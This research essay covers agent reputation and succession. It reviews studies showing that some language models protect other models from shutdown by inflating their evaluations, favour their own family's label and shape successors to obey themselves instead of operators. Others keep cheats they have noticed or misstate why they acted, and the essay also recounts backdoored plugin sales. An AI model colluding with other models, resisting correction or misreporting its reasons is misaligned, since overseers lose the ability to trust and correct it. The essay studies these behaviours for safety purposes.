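A model might protect its successor's record because it regards the record as its own. Whether it does depends on what "the same AI" means. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) compares five answers. A model could be its weights (the numbers that training produces), one running copy, a whole family of models, a goal, or a set of stable preferences, close to what people call character. Hao and Ho cite the philosopher David Chalmers for the running-copy view and *The Artificial Self*, by Douglas and colleagues, for the family view.

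Researchers trained five open models on each answer to what "I" means, using 1,200 short dialogues that stated the answer but expressed no wishes. They then asked the models to approve a plan to shut them down and hand their work to an equally good replacement. In another scenario, the model had built a more capable successor that would replace it. The model could train the successor as its own continuation, make the successor obey it, or make the successor follow the operator.

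| What "I" means | Is a newer model in the family "me"? | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Trains its successor as its continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | Unclear | 47% | 58% | 4% |
| Weights | No | 74% | 18% | 11% |
| Running copy | No | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| Family | Yes | 74% | 28% | 48% |
| Goal | If it has the same goal | 95% | 52% | 44% |
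| Preferences | If it has the same preferences | 84% | 13% | 43% |

Under the first two definitions, an ordinary upgrade ends the model, and the successor's record belongs to a different model. A model that identifies with its family, its goal or its preferences could see the record as its own. But without the added training, models identified even an identical copy as themselves in fewer than 1 per cent of answers, so an operator can't assume that an ordinary model would see its successor's record as its own.

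Training a model to identify with its successor might make it take better care of the successor's record, but also make it less willing to let people decide what the successor will be like. Untrained models left decisions about the successor to the operator in 96 per cent of answers. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in 41 to 46 per cent.

Identifying with a model family is also different from identifying with an agent. If ParcelDesk's operator replaces an OpenAI model with one from Anthropic, the record passes to another family, and the outgoing model's loyalty to its own family gives it no reason to protect that record. Zhao and Zhao treat the model as a replaceable part, so they would say ParcelDesk survives the switch, but the outgoing model still makes the choices. Its files can include instructions to look after ParcelDesk's future, but models differ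 widely in how well they follow such instructions.

### Loyalty to a label

Some models already favour their own family without special training. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how often five models helped, comforted or protected another model in seven simulated settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did more for models from their own family, while Grok 4.3 did less for other Grok models.

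In one setting, Claude could share resources with another agent. It did so 51 per cent of the time when the other agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, and 15 per cent of the time when the other agent was Claude Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Only the label, not the underlying model, had a clear effect on how often Claude shared.

Family labels can divide agents even when they don't refer to real families. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked groups of 9 to 25 agents to agree on a leader or on whom to exclude. When the agents could see each other's model families, the groups split along those lines, although nothing in the task rewarded it. They split the same way when the researchers shuffled the family names or replaced them with colours. In tasks that required cooperation, labels cut the groups'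 success rate from 96 to 81 per cent.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds that models go along with a majority less often when it is labeled as another group, even if the label is as arbitrary as "Blue" or "Green". This effect was larger than the extra trust models placed in their own group.

This looks more like a reaction to names than concern for a shared future. A label, true or false, could therefore raise or lower a model's concern for its successor. None of these three studies involved a successor, and a model that favoured its successor would not necessarily behave honestly. Cassel and colleagues cite a study by Potter and colleagues in which all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, using methods that included inflating that model's evaluations.

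A model might also reason that a similar model will make the same choice it does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play one round of the prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time when the similarity score was 80 per cent, but never at higher scores.

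Most of the models' reasoning was self-interested. They reasoned that if the other player thinks as they do, cooperating makes the other player more likely to cooperate too, which benefits them immediately. A successor acts only after the model has retired, so a self-interested model gains nothing from the successor's choices. The model may have benefited from a predecessor that thought the same way and left it a clean record, but stealing now won't take that benefit away.

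### Behaving well until the end

A model that behaves well out of habit doesn't need a stake in the future or to know whether anyone will inherit its record. One way to look for such a habit is to use games with a fixed last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on a range of games, including ten-round cooperation games in which the prompts stated the number of rounds.

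Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in round 1 and more than 54 per cent through round 9, but never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in round 1 and 57 per cent of the time in round 10, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round.

Some of Claude's decline may be retaliation. When Affonso tested the most advanced models against programmed opponents, some of which always cheated, Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated with an opponent that had just cheated it. Its cooperation in the last round could reflect a trained preference for fairness, but Affonso notes it could also mean the model doesn't reason backwards from the end when deciding whether to cooperate.

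Other experiments suggest that models' reactions to a known end vary widely. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), cooperation faded gradually as the end approached. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested smaller models and found that most behaved the same whether the game had a known end or could stop by chance. Only the largest tuned model, with 32 billion parameters, cooperated more when the end was uncertain, and none reasoned backwards from the last round.

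Models can keep cooperating when they don't know that an end is coming. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game lasted 15 rounds, but the players were told nothing about the length, and average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent throughout. An operator could in principle get a similar effect by not telling ParcelDesk's model when it will retire, but the model may be able to look up the date.

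Training can also change behaviour in situations it did not cover. Anthropic later reported that it had cut the misconduct rate to zero in tests like the blackmail one by training Claude on chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. The tests required the model to act through tools, which the chats did not involve.

Such a habit may not carry over to the next version. In Affonso's games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 per cent over four versions. All of these results come from games played for points, so they may not predict what a model would do with a shop's money.

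### Rewards and penalties before retirement

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that a penalty can deter an AI if it sets back that AI's goals, but not if it falls on a different AI. They therefore look for lasting units with stable, coherent goals, which need not match a single model or running copy, and propose putting these units inside companies run by AIs.

If the outgoing model steals and the registry marks down its successor, the penalty hurts the operator but affects the outgoing model only if it cares about the successor. To affect the model directly, a penalty has to arrive while the model is still running. Suppose shops take two weeks to notice that a courier isn't coming. The operator could stop the model from handling money two weeks before retirement, keep it on harmless work such as answering questions about old bookings, and review its last jobs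 during that time. If the model could take payments after the review, it could steal then and be retired before anyone noticed.

The reward or penalty also has to matter to the model. It might be a longer period of service, an earlier shutdown, or money spent on a goal the model has been pursuing. Shutdown may be a weak threat to an ordinary model, since Hao and Ho's untrained models usually accepted replacement by an unrelated system. But Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in Affonso's games until its opponent could no longer respond, so a review after the last job might restrain a model like that.

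The operator also has a last-period problem. It could promise the model a reward for honest work and then withhold it once the model is retired and can't complain. If the model expects this, the promise gives it no reason to work honestly. The promise would be more believable if later models could check whether the operator had kept its earlier promises, or if a third party held the reward.

### What models say and what they do

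Hao and Ho measured only what models chose in hypothetical questions. Such answers can predict actions well when the situation is clear. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave an older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, choices between doing harm to preserve a goal and refusing but losing the goal. The probabilities it gave the two answers in a one-word choice almost perfectly predicted which action it then took with a tool.

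How the choice was presented still changed the results. Adding a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse. The model did harm more often when it had to respond by using a tool instead of writing freely, and less often when it had to discover the facts by reading a mailbox. In most of the mailbox runs without harm, the model never reached a decision, rather than refusing.

The rate of harm is the share of runs that reach a decision multiplied by the share of those decisions that are harmful. A 10 per cent rate could come from a model that always reached a decision and chose harm one time in ten, or from one that reached a decision in a fifth of runs and chose harm in half of them. The second model is much more dangerous to an operator that describes the situation clearly in the prompt.

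Models can also recognise misconduct without correcting it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested models on taking over work in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record. Leading models passed 81 per cent of these tests, compared with 97 per cent when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures, the cheat remained in the final code. The new model had often pointed out that the cheat was wrong and then kept it.

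Models' explanations can also be misleading. In Cassel and colleagues' experiment, Claude usually said that it gave resources to an agent labelled as Claude because this was the most efficient choice, and that it kept them from agents with other labels because it was focusing on its own task. ParcelDesk's model might likewise misstate why it protected the record.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies only whether the successor inherits the record. Researchers could do this by having a model run a simulated ParcelDesk for 20 bookings. Each booking would give it a chance to keep a shop's money, which would help it meet the earnings goal in its prompt. Every copy would learn that it will retire after booking 20 and that a new model will take over under the same name. Half the copies, chosen at random, would also learn that the successor will start with the old ratings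 and complaints, and the other half that it will start with a blank record. Both messages would mention the record, so neither group would have more reason to think about it.

The main result would be the difference in theft between the two groups at booking 20. A third group that expected to continue would show whether retirement causes any extra theft. If it doesn't, there is no extra theft for inheritance to prevent. Further versions of the experiment could distinguish between possible reasons for a difference.

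| Change to the experiment | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The successor has a different goal | Whether the model protects the record for the sake of its goal |
| The successor comes from another model family | Whether loyalty to its family matters |
| The successor has a false family label | Whether the label alone is enough |
| The model can edit the complaints | Whether inheritance leads to honesty or to cover-ups |
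| The operator reviews booking 20 before shutdown | Whether an early penalty works better than inheritance |

This test would need many more runs than the 20 per model that Lynch and colleagues used for their simulated workplaces. Each group would need about 200 runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in theft from 20 to 10 per cent, and about 2,300 if theft is rare and falls from 2 to 1 per cent. The researchers should also repeat the test with several wordings, and separately count the runs in which the model never noticed it could steal.

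Some models may also guess they are in a test. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulated workplaces, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised this possibility in 12 of 20 runs. A model that suspects this may not believe that it is about to be retired or that it will have a successor.

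## Case reports: trusted software and accounts that turned malicious after changing hands

Small programs such as browser extensions and website plugins have changed hands for years, often under names that many people trust. These cases show what a buyer can do with an inherited reputation. They aren't evidence of how an AI model would behave, because the owners are people and companies.

An extension adds a feature to a web browser, and a plugin adds one to a website. Most update without asking the user when the owner publishes a new version in an online store. Someone who buys a popular extension therefore gets its current users along with its ratings, whereas in the economists' theories the buyer of a name has to win each customer again. A buyer of ParcelDesk would have the same advantage with any shop that had given it standing permission to charge an account.

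Control of trusted software or an account can pass by sale, free handover or theft, and sometimes a long-standing owner turns malicious. Only sales and free handovers test the inheritance of reputation, but the other cases help show how much of the harm comes from that inheritance.

### Sales

The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension that saved memory by pausing unused tabs, had about two million users. In June 2020 its creator, Dean Oemcke, passed it to a new owner. According to *Malware in open-source web extensions* (McConnell, 2021), Oemcke announced the purchase on the project's GitHub page but did not identify the buyer. One user complained in *The (not so) Great Suspender, and risks with browser extensions* that the owner shown in the Chrome Web Store had looked the same after the sale.

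In October, the new owner released a version that ran code from an outside server. Volunteers who investigated suspected advertising fraud or password theft, but could not establish exactly what the code did. They warned others, replaced their own copies and mostly moved on. A month later the owner released a version without the code, but most installed copies never received it. Microsoft's Edge browser was reportedly flagging the extension as malware by 23 November (CNCF, *The Great Suspender*, 2021). Google did not remove it until February 2021.

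McConnell describes a similar sale by Hugo Xu, creator of the extensions Nano Adblocker and Nano Defender. Xu was exhausted by keeping them up to date and sold both to an undisclosed group of developers. The new owners almost immediately began collecting personal data from Nano Defender's 200,000 or more users.

A larger sale involved Essential Plugin, a business with more than 30 free plugins for WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* traces its history. A team in India started the business around 2015. Its revenue had fallen by 35 to 45 per cent by late 2024, and one of the founders listed it on Flippa, a public marketplace. A buyer paid a six-figure sum for it in early 2025.

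The buyer's first change to the code, in August 2025, added a backdoor, a hidden way into the websites that used the plugins. The release note described it as a compatibility check. Eight months later, the buyer used the backdoor to put spam on those sites. Only Google's search crawler could see the spam, so the sites' owners didn't notice it. The plugins had 400,000 installations, according to InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026), and webhosting.today (2026) reports that the attack hit more than 20,000 sites.

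WordPress.org, which runs the main plugin directory, closed all 31 plugins on 7 April 2026 and forced an update on the affected sites the next day. The update disabled the backdoor but left the spam in place. Nobody had told users that the plugins had a new owner.

The Hacker News (2026) reports two much smaller cases, both involving extensions by the same developer. The developer published QuickLens, a search tool, in October 2025 and listed it for sale two days later. A new owner took over on 1 February 2026 and 16 days later released a malicious version that kept all the original features working. ShotBird, a screenshot tool, had carried Google's "Featured" badge for about a year when it changed hands that month. Its new owner used it to trick people into installing software that could steal their passwords.

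Some buyers do less harm. Mosajjal's *Dark Mode Google Docs Added Advertising After an Ownership Change* compares two versions of an extension with about 500,000 installations. The newer version, released shortly after the extension changed owners, added an advertising banner and counted how often people saw and clicked it. Mosajjal found no evidence of password theft. WP Tavern's *Plugin Directory Limits Ownership and Committer Changes* describes how the new owners of WP User Avatar, a plugin with 400,000 users, turned it into a full membership system overnight. Filipovich's model doesn't cover buyers like these, who use up a good reputation by annoying users, because it has no degrees of cheating.

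### Did the prospect of a sale keep the sellers honest?

The sellers in these cases seem to have behaved well until they sold, and the buyers then exploited the reputation they had bought. That matches the theories in which dishonest buyers want very good reputations, but it is weak evidence that the prospect of a good sale price kept the sellers honest. Xu sold because of the workload, and Oemcke had maintained The Great Suspender for a long time before deciding to move on. QuickLens fits that explanation best, because its developer was looking for a buyer from the first week and the extension stayed clean until it had one. The sample is also biased, because an owner who cheats before selling may have no good reputation left to sell, and the case then never appears as a sale.

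The Essential Plugin case suggests why a dishonest buyer can win the bidding. ParcelDesk's name is worth 100 to an honest buyer and at most 60 to a thief. If honest earnings fell by 40 per cent, to 6 per period, the name would be worth only 60 to an honest buyer. If they fell further and the amount that can be stolen stayed the same, a thief could outbid the honest buyer. That amount may well stay the same when a plugin's revenue falls, because Essential Plugin lost revenue but still had hundreds of thousands of installations to exploit.

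Many extensions earn nothing, so a dishonest buyer can outbid an honest one with almost any offer. Chipp.in reports that popular extensions can sell for five or six figures, depending mainly on user numbers but also on ratings and track record. Essential Plugin's six-figure price works out to between 25 cents and $2.50 per installation. According to anchor.host, a buyer paid $15,000 in 2017 for Display Widgets, which had 200,000 installations, or 7.5 cents each. The buyer filled the plugin with payday loan spam and later compromised at least nine plugins in the same way.

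The prospect of a good sale price can give a retiring owner a reason to treat customers well until the sale, as in Kreps's theory. But the seller gets the money whoever the buyer is, so the buyer can be a thief who exploits those customers as soon as the sale is complete.

### Free handovers

Raymond Hill, who created the ad blocker uBlock, handed it to another developer. In McConnell's account, the project then began asking for donations and eventually allowed some advertisers' ads through. Hill went back to work on a separate copy, uBlock Origin, which is now widely used. An operator who sells ParcelDesk and keeps a working copy is a problem for the buyer, but can also offer customers a replacement if the buyer misuses the original, provided they hear about it.

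Two better-known handovers ended in attacks. In 2018, the maintainer of event-stream, a component in many JavaScript programs, gave publishing rights to a volunteer who had offered to take it over. The volunteer soon added code designed to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet app. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had added the backdoor after doing useful work on xz for more than two years and becoming one of its maintainers.

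These successors gained control by working for it, like the junior workers in Bardsley and colleagues' laboratory firms. The successor in the xz case did a great deal of work, so a long and useful apprenticeship is only moderate evidence of good intentions when the successor will gain access to millions of computers.

### Stolen access and owners who stayed

In the same week as the Essential Plugin attack, attackers broke into the update system for Smart Slider 3 Pro, another WordPress plugin. The plugin had more than 800,000 installations, according to The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them*, and the malicious version went unnoticed for about six hours. An attack on an extension made by the security company Cyberhaven affected about 400,000 users and went undetected for roughly 25 hours, according to *The Ownership Transfer Blind Spot*, a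 post from a security vendor.

Software can do harm for much longer when its owner stays the same. ShadyPanda, a group named by researchers at Koi Security, ran ordinary browser extensions for years before turning them against their users. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that five of the extensions, with 300,000 users, worked normally from 2018 until an update in mid-2024 began recording the websites people visited. The same publisher ran a separate spying operation on Edge through five more extensions with about 4 million users. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) reports that Microsoft removed the Edge extensions after Koi published its findings in December 2025.

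| Case | Clean record | How control passed | Did users hear of it? | Time to discovery | Users or installations | What the platform did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Suspender, 2020 | Years under its creator | Sale | Only on GitHub, without the buyer's name | Within weeks | 2 million | Removed it after 4 months and disabled installed copies |
| Essential Plugin, 2025–26 | About 10 years | Sale | No | 8 months | 400,000 | Closed 31 plugins and forced an update |
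| QuickLens, 2026 | 4 months | Sale | No | Under 6 weeks | 7,000 | Stopped offering it |
| ShotBird, 2026 | 15 months | Probably a sale | No | Weeks | 800 | Still offered it when the report came out |
| Smart Slider 3 Pro, 2026 | Owner stayed honest | Break-in | Does not apply | 6 hours | 800,000 | Did not run the update system |
| ShadyPanda's five older extensions, 2024–25 | About 6 years | No change | Does not apply | About 17 months | 300,000 | Microsoft removed the related Edge extensions |

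The two break-ins were discovered within about a day, while the buyer of Essential Plugin and the owner of ShadyPanda's extensions went undetected for months. After a break-in, the original owner is still around to notice and report it, but after a sale, the person best placed to notice is the one doing the harm. Timing also explains part of the gap, because a thief has to act before the owner locks them out, whereas a buyer can wait. Once Essential Plugin's buyer used the backdoor, WordPress.org closed the plugins within about two days.

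ShadyPanda's campaign reached more people than all the sales described here combined. A store that discounted an extension's record at every change of owner would have missed it. ShadyPanda is closer to the agents in Gatta and colleagues' model, whose temptation grows with their record, although the group may also have planned the whole campaign from the start.

### How often a transfer goes wrong

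Security reports describe the transfers that end badly. To judge the risk of a change of owner, users would also need to know how many transfers are harmless, and none of the published studies found for these stores counts them.

*Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) puts the number of active Chrome extensions at nearly 200,000. Suppose that 1 per cent of them changed owner each year and ten of those turned malicious. Then about 0.5 per cent of the 2,000 transfers would be harmful. If only 0.1 per cent changed owner, the same ten cases would make up about 5 per cent of transfers. To work out how much a sale adds to the risk, users would also need to know how often extensions that had not changed hands turn malicious.

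Many developers are potential sellers. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that developers had effectively abandoned more than 100,000 of about 150,000 extensions, or had not updated them in more than two years. For code libraries, the closest figure comes from *Small World with High Risks* (2019), a study of npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. It found that a package has an average of 1.35 maintainers over its lifetime, and that the 5,000 most popular packages average 2.83. If every maintainer after the first were a successor, packages would change hands 0.35 times on average, and the popular ones 1.83 times. The true numbers are probably lower because many maintainers work side by side, though the count would miss anyone who bought an existing account.

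Researchers can also look for malicious updates without knowing who owns an extension. *You've Changed* (Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos, 2020) compared successive versions of extensions, searched for changes like those in known malicious ones, and found 143 malicious extensions in 21 groups. If the stores released their transfer records, researchers could run the same comparison on extensions with and without a recent change of owner to get the missing rates of malicious updates.

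Sales of social media accounts are easier to measure because sellers advertise openly. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts on offer across 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median price was $157, but the total was more than $64 million, an average of about $1,700 per account, so a small number of accounts must be very expensive. The study links the trade to fake engagement and to people who collect accounts for later fraud.

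Social media platforms prohibit these sales, but the market exists anyway, so TAP's ban on transfers would probably not end the trade in agents' records either. The median name comparable to ParcelDesk might sell for very little, but one with thousands of good bookings would be among the most expensive.

### What the stores require in 2026

**Chrome.** Developers ask Google's support service to move an extension to another account. CyberScoop reports that security researcher John Tuckner tried this by buying an extension for $50 and paying a $5 fee to transfer it. He called it "absolutely impossible" for users to know when an extension has changed owner. Answering questions from CB (2024) in *Transferring Items to new Developer Account Questions*, Patrick Kettner of Google said that a transfer did not affect the extension's Featured badge or creation date. The buyer of a Featured extension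 therefore also got Google's endorsement.

Microsoft asks both parties to confirm the transfer of an Edge extension, and the transfer usually takes about three weeks. According to Microsoft's *Transfer ownership of an extension*, the listing shows the old owner's name until the new owner publishes an update. The public may therefore first learn of a sale when the buyer releases their first version.

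**Firefox.** Owners can transfer an add-on without contacting Mozilla, according to Mozilla's *Signing and distributing your add-on*. Mozilla runs automated checks on every version before signing it, and staff can review any add-on later.

**WordPress.** According to *Transferring Your Plugin to a New Owner*, owners can transfer plugins with fewer than 10,000 users themselves. For larger or featured plugins, the owner must email the plugins team a reason and the new owner's account name. The team processes most requests without difficulty but may refuse one if it doubts that the owner sent it. *Take Over an Existing Plugin* also requires anyone who adopts an abandoned plugin to name the new owner in its description file.

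These checks mostly establish that the seller really wants to sell. They protect owners against account theft, but a genuine sale to a thief passes all of them. A signed key rotation has the same weakness.

WP Tavern's *Should WordPress Notify Users of Plugin Ownership Changes?* argued in 2020 that users should be told when a plugin changes owners. Six years later, anchor.host found that WordPress.org still sent no such notice. WP Tavern also pointed out that ownership changes can be hard to detect, because a company can change hands without any change to its WordPress.org account. Chrome users can install *Under New Management*, an extension from the Chrome Web Store that warns them when a developer's listed details change. It has 9,000 users and was last updated in April 2024.

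Google has changed its Chrome Web Store rules this year without addressing sales directly. *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026) announced that from 1 August developers must tell users if they change how they handle data after installation. An honest buyer who plans to sell users' data would have to say so, but the rule wouldn't stop a buyer willing to break it. *Chrome Web Store updates* (Bay, 2026) announced that ratings will give more weight to recent reviews and that Google will end the Featured badge later this year. Both of these changes reduce the reputation a buyer inherits, even when Google doesn't know about the sale. Recent reviews would quickly reflect a change like WP User Avatar's, but they would have helped little with Essential Plugin, whose users had nothing to complain about for eight months.

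WordPress.org has gone furthest, by checking what each owner releases. In June 2026, it began holding back every new plugin version for up to 24 hours. *Protect The Shire* (2026), the post announcing the delay, gives the Essential Plugin sale as one reason. The delay is now six hours, while several AI models and a security scanner examine the changes, according to *Automated security review for plugin releases*. On 28 July, the system flagged a backdoor in a plugin with around 20,000 installations before the update reached anyone through WordPress.org. The team closed the plugin 26 minutes after the security company Wordfence alerted them. WordPress.org now blocks high-risk versions automatically.

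The review matters more than the delay, because a six-hour delay would not expose code that does nothing for eight months. Review works equally well whether an update comes from a buyer, a thief or an owner like ShadyPanda. It covers only what passes through WordPress.org, so it would not have stopped the Smart Slider update. An agent is harder to review because changes to its prompt don't pass through a store.

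For agents, limiting access after a sale may be more practical. Suppose shops learn that ParcelDesk has a new owner and pay couriers directly for the next five periods instead of sending ParcelDesk the money. ParcelDesk still earns its fee of 10 per period, so an honest buyer would still pay up to 100 for the name. A thief would have to wait five periods to steal 60, which makes the theft worth only about 35 today. The thief could collect honest fees while waiting, but somebody would have to do the work. A thief unwilling to do it would bid only about 35, and would now lose the auction even if ParcelDesk's honest earnings had fallen to 4 per period.

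## Field data: abandoned names and selectively claimed ancestors

The buyers of Essential Plugin and ShotBird wanted users to trust the old record. An operator whose agent has a bad record wants to hide it, and signed key chains make that easy. If ParcelDesk has served its shops well, its operator can use the old key to authorise a successor and claim the good bookings. If ParcelDesk has stolen, the operator can abandon the old key, register a new one and look like any other beginner. A signature can prove that an agent has a particular predecessor, but not that it has none. Self-reported lineages will therefore include good ancestors and leave out bad ones.

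### When silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument that hiding a bad past should fail. The argument assumes that sellers can stay silent but can't lie, and that customers know every seller has something to reveal.

Suppose five agents each have a predecessor and can prove its success rate, and the rates are 99, 95, 90, 80 and 60 per cent. If all five stay silent, shops expect the average, 84.8 per cent, from each. The best three would do better to reveal their rates. Shops then expect 70 per cent from the two that are still silent, so the agent with 80 per cent reveals its rate too. Only one agent is then silent, and shops know its rate is 60 per cent.

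The argument fails when some agents have nothing to reveal. Suppose 100 agents register. Eighty are newcomers with an average success rate of 85 per cent, ten have predecessors with a rate of 95 per cent, and ten have predecessors with a rate of 60 per cent. If the ten good successors reveal their past, the silent group consists of 80 newcomers and ten bad successors, and its average is 82.2 per cent. Shops cannot tell the two apart, so they treat the bad successors much better, and the newcomers slightly worse, than their success rates justify.

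With only ten true newcomers, the silent group would average 72.5 per cent, so a bad successor would lose more by staying silent. Agent registries are young and most of their entries have no history, so a bad successor can hide in them easily. Shops can still learn something from silence when they know that an operator has a past. If a company that has sold agents for three years registers one with no predecessor, a shop can ask what happened to the others.

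### Plumbers, banks and eBay sellers

McDevitt (2011), in *Names and Reputations*, found that a residential plumbing firm with a record of complaints one standard deviation above the mean was 133.2 per cent more likely to change its name. This fits theories in which a firm drops its name once customers would trust a newcomer more. Firms with longer track records were less likely to change their names or close.

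A name change is still weak evidence against any particular firm. If one firm in six had that many complaints and the other five changed their names at the ordinary rate, the firms with many complaints would account for only about 32 per cent of name changes.

Some firms also have innocent reasons to change their names. *Banking on a Corporate Rebrand* studies American banks with German names after the US entered the First World War in 1917. The public turned against anything that sounded German, regardless of how well the banks were run. The few banks that kept their names lost assets, deposits and market share relative to other banks, and those that rebranded fared better.

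A firm can also use several names at once. In his companion paper, *"A" Business by Any Other Name* (2011), McDevitt found that plumbing firms with more than one name received more complaints. An operator could similarly run several agents and send new customers to whichever had the cleanest record.

The best-known field evidence on how sellers behave just before they leave comes from eBay. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual sellers' feedback over time. When a seller received its first negative rating, its sales went from growing 5 per cent a week to shrinking 8 per cent a week. A seller with 100 sales a week would have about 163 after ten weeks of that growth, or about 43 after ten weeks of that decline.

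Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first and did much less damage. Buyers might have become more willing to complain, so Cabral and Hortaçsu had a student compare the comments without knowing which came first. The student judged the second comment nastier in 51 per cent of cases, which is no different from chance. They conclude that the sellers changed, making less effort once their reputations were damaged and they had less to protect.

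Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. The last-period problem predicts this pattern, but we would also expect it if a seller fell ill or lost a supplier, disappointed some buyers and then gave up. The data show that conduct gets worse before an exit, but not how much of the decline sellers planned.

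Cabral and Hortaçsu also point out that a seller can build good feedback by buying things before starting to sell. ParcelDesk's operator could similarly have the agent pay for many small services, collect ratings as a reliable customer, and then offer to hold shops' money. A registry could prevent this by keeping customer ratings separate from supplier ratings.

### Trucking firms that come back

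In August 2008, a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking and bus firms in the US, had ordered the operator off the road two months earlier, but the operator had continued under a new identity. At the time, a firm could do this by applying online with the same name, address and phone number, because FMCSA had no process for detecting it.

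Americans call such firms "chameleon carriers". The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, visited some for a 2009 report. It found one "new" coach company in a California shop with the closed company's brochures and business cards still on the counter.

GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) describes a search of registration data for motor carriers that may have re-registered under a new identity to escape their records. GAO compared about 326,000 firms that registered from 2005 to 2010 with every firm registered since 1974. It marked a new firm as a suspect if its name, address, phone number or other details closely matched those of an older firm that had a motive to disappear, such as a severe crash, a fine, a shutdown order or a bankruptcy. The number of suspects rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010 but stayed below 2 per cent of new firms.

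| After registering, by the end of 2010 | 5,640 suspects | 320,597 other new firms |
|---|---|---|
| Had a crash with a death or injury | 18% | 6% |
| Received a fine | 6% | 2% |
| Received a shutdown order | 7% | 11% |

The crash figures probably overstate the difference. Thousands of new firms leave the industry soon after applying, and GAO did not exclude firms that never operated. A firm that matches an older one is more likely to have trucks on the road, and so more likely to crash.

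Many of the suspected firms must also be innocent. Owners re-register after a divorce, a death or a move, and unrelated firms sometimes choose the same name. GAO found that older firms with a motive were about twice as likely to match a new firm as those without one. If firms with a motive match new firms for innocent reasons as often as the others do, about half of their matches are innocent.

In April 2012, FMCSA adopted a rule, *§386.73 Operations out of service and record consolidation proceedings*, that lets it join the two records. It can treat a new firm as a reincarnation of an old one if there is "substantial continuity" between them, and can treat firms as affiliates if they share an owner or are under common control. The rule lists 13 factors to consider, including managers, phone numbers, vehicles, insurance, drivers, customers and the price paid for any assets. If the purpose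 of the reincarnation or affiliation was to escape a penalty, an order or a bad record, FMCSA can shut the firm down or merge the records "for all purposes". The firm has 15 days to appeal, and an appeal normally suspends the order.

The regulator makes the link and the firm has to object to it, which reverses the usual order in an agent registry. However, the regulator has rarely used this power. In *Chameleon Carriers* (June 2026), transport lawyers Todd and Rice call enforcement so far "essentially nonexistent".

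FMCSA does much more when firms apply. In a letter to Senator Grassley, FMCSA (2026) reports that it has investigated about 1,400 applications for signs of reincarnation since January 2025 and refused more than 600, about 43 per cent. GAO had explained that this is the better time to act because a firm has to satisfy the regulator before it gets permission to operate, whereas afterwards the regulator has to prove its case.

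Some firms also seem to avoid the check. From 2008 to 2011, FMCSA checked every application from hired bus and house-moving firms but not from freight firms. Of the 3,002 moving firms that applied, 551 withdrew and 527 changed their applications to freight. FMCSA officials suspected that some did so to avoid the check. According to GAO, FMCSA extended the checks to freight firms in 2016.

Since May 2026, applicants have also had to prove who they are. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026) describes face scans and checks of government identity documents. An agent registry that did this could tell most returning operators from true newcomers, so an applicant's silence about earlier registrations would be informative again. An operator could still ask a relative or an employee to apply, which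 is why US law also considers family relationships. FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026) reports on a bill before Congress that would let the transportation secretary cancel some registration numbers immediately.

### Undisclosed base models

Developers can also be selective about which of a model's ancestors they claim. Many build a model by further training somebody else's open model, whose weights anyone can download. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis arguing that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it.

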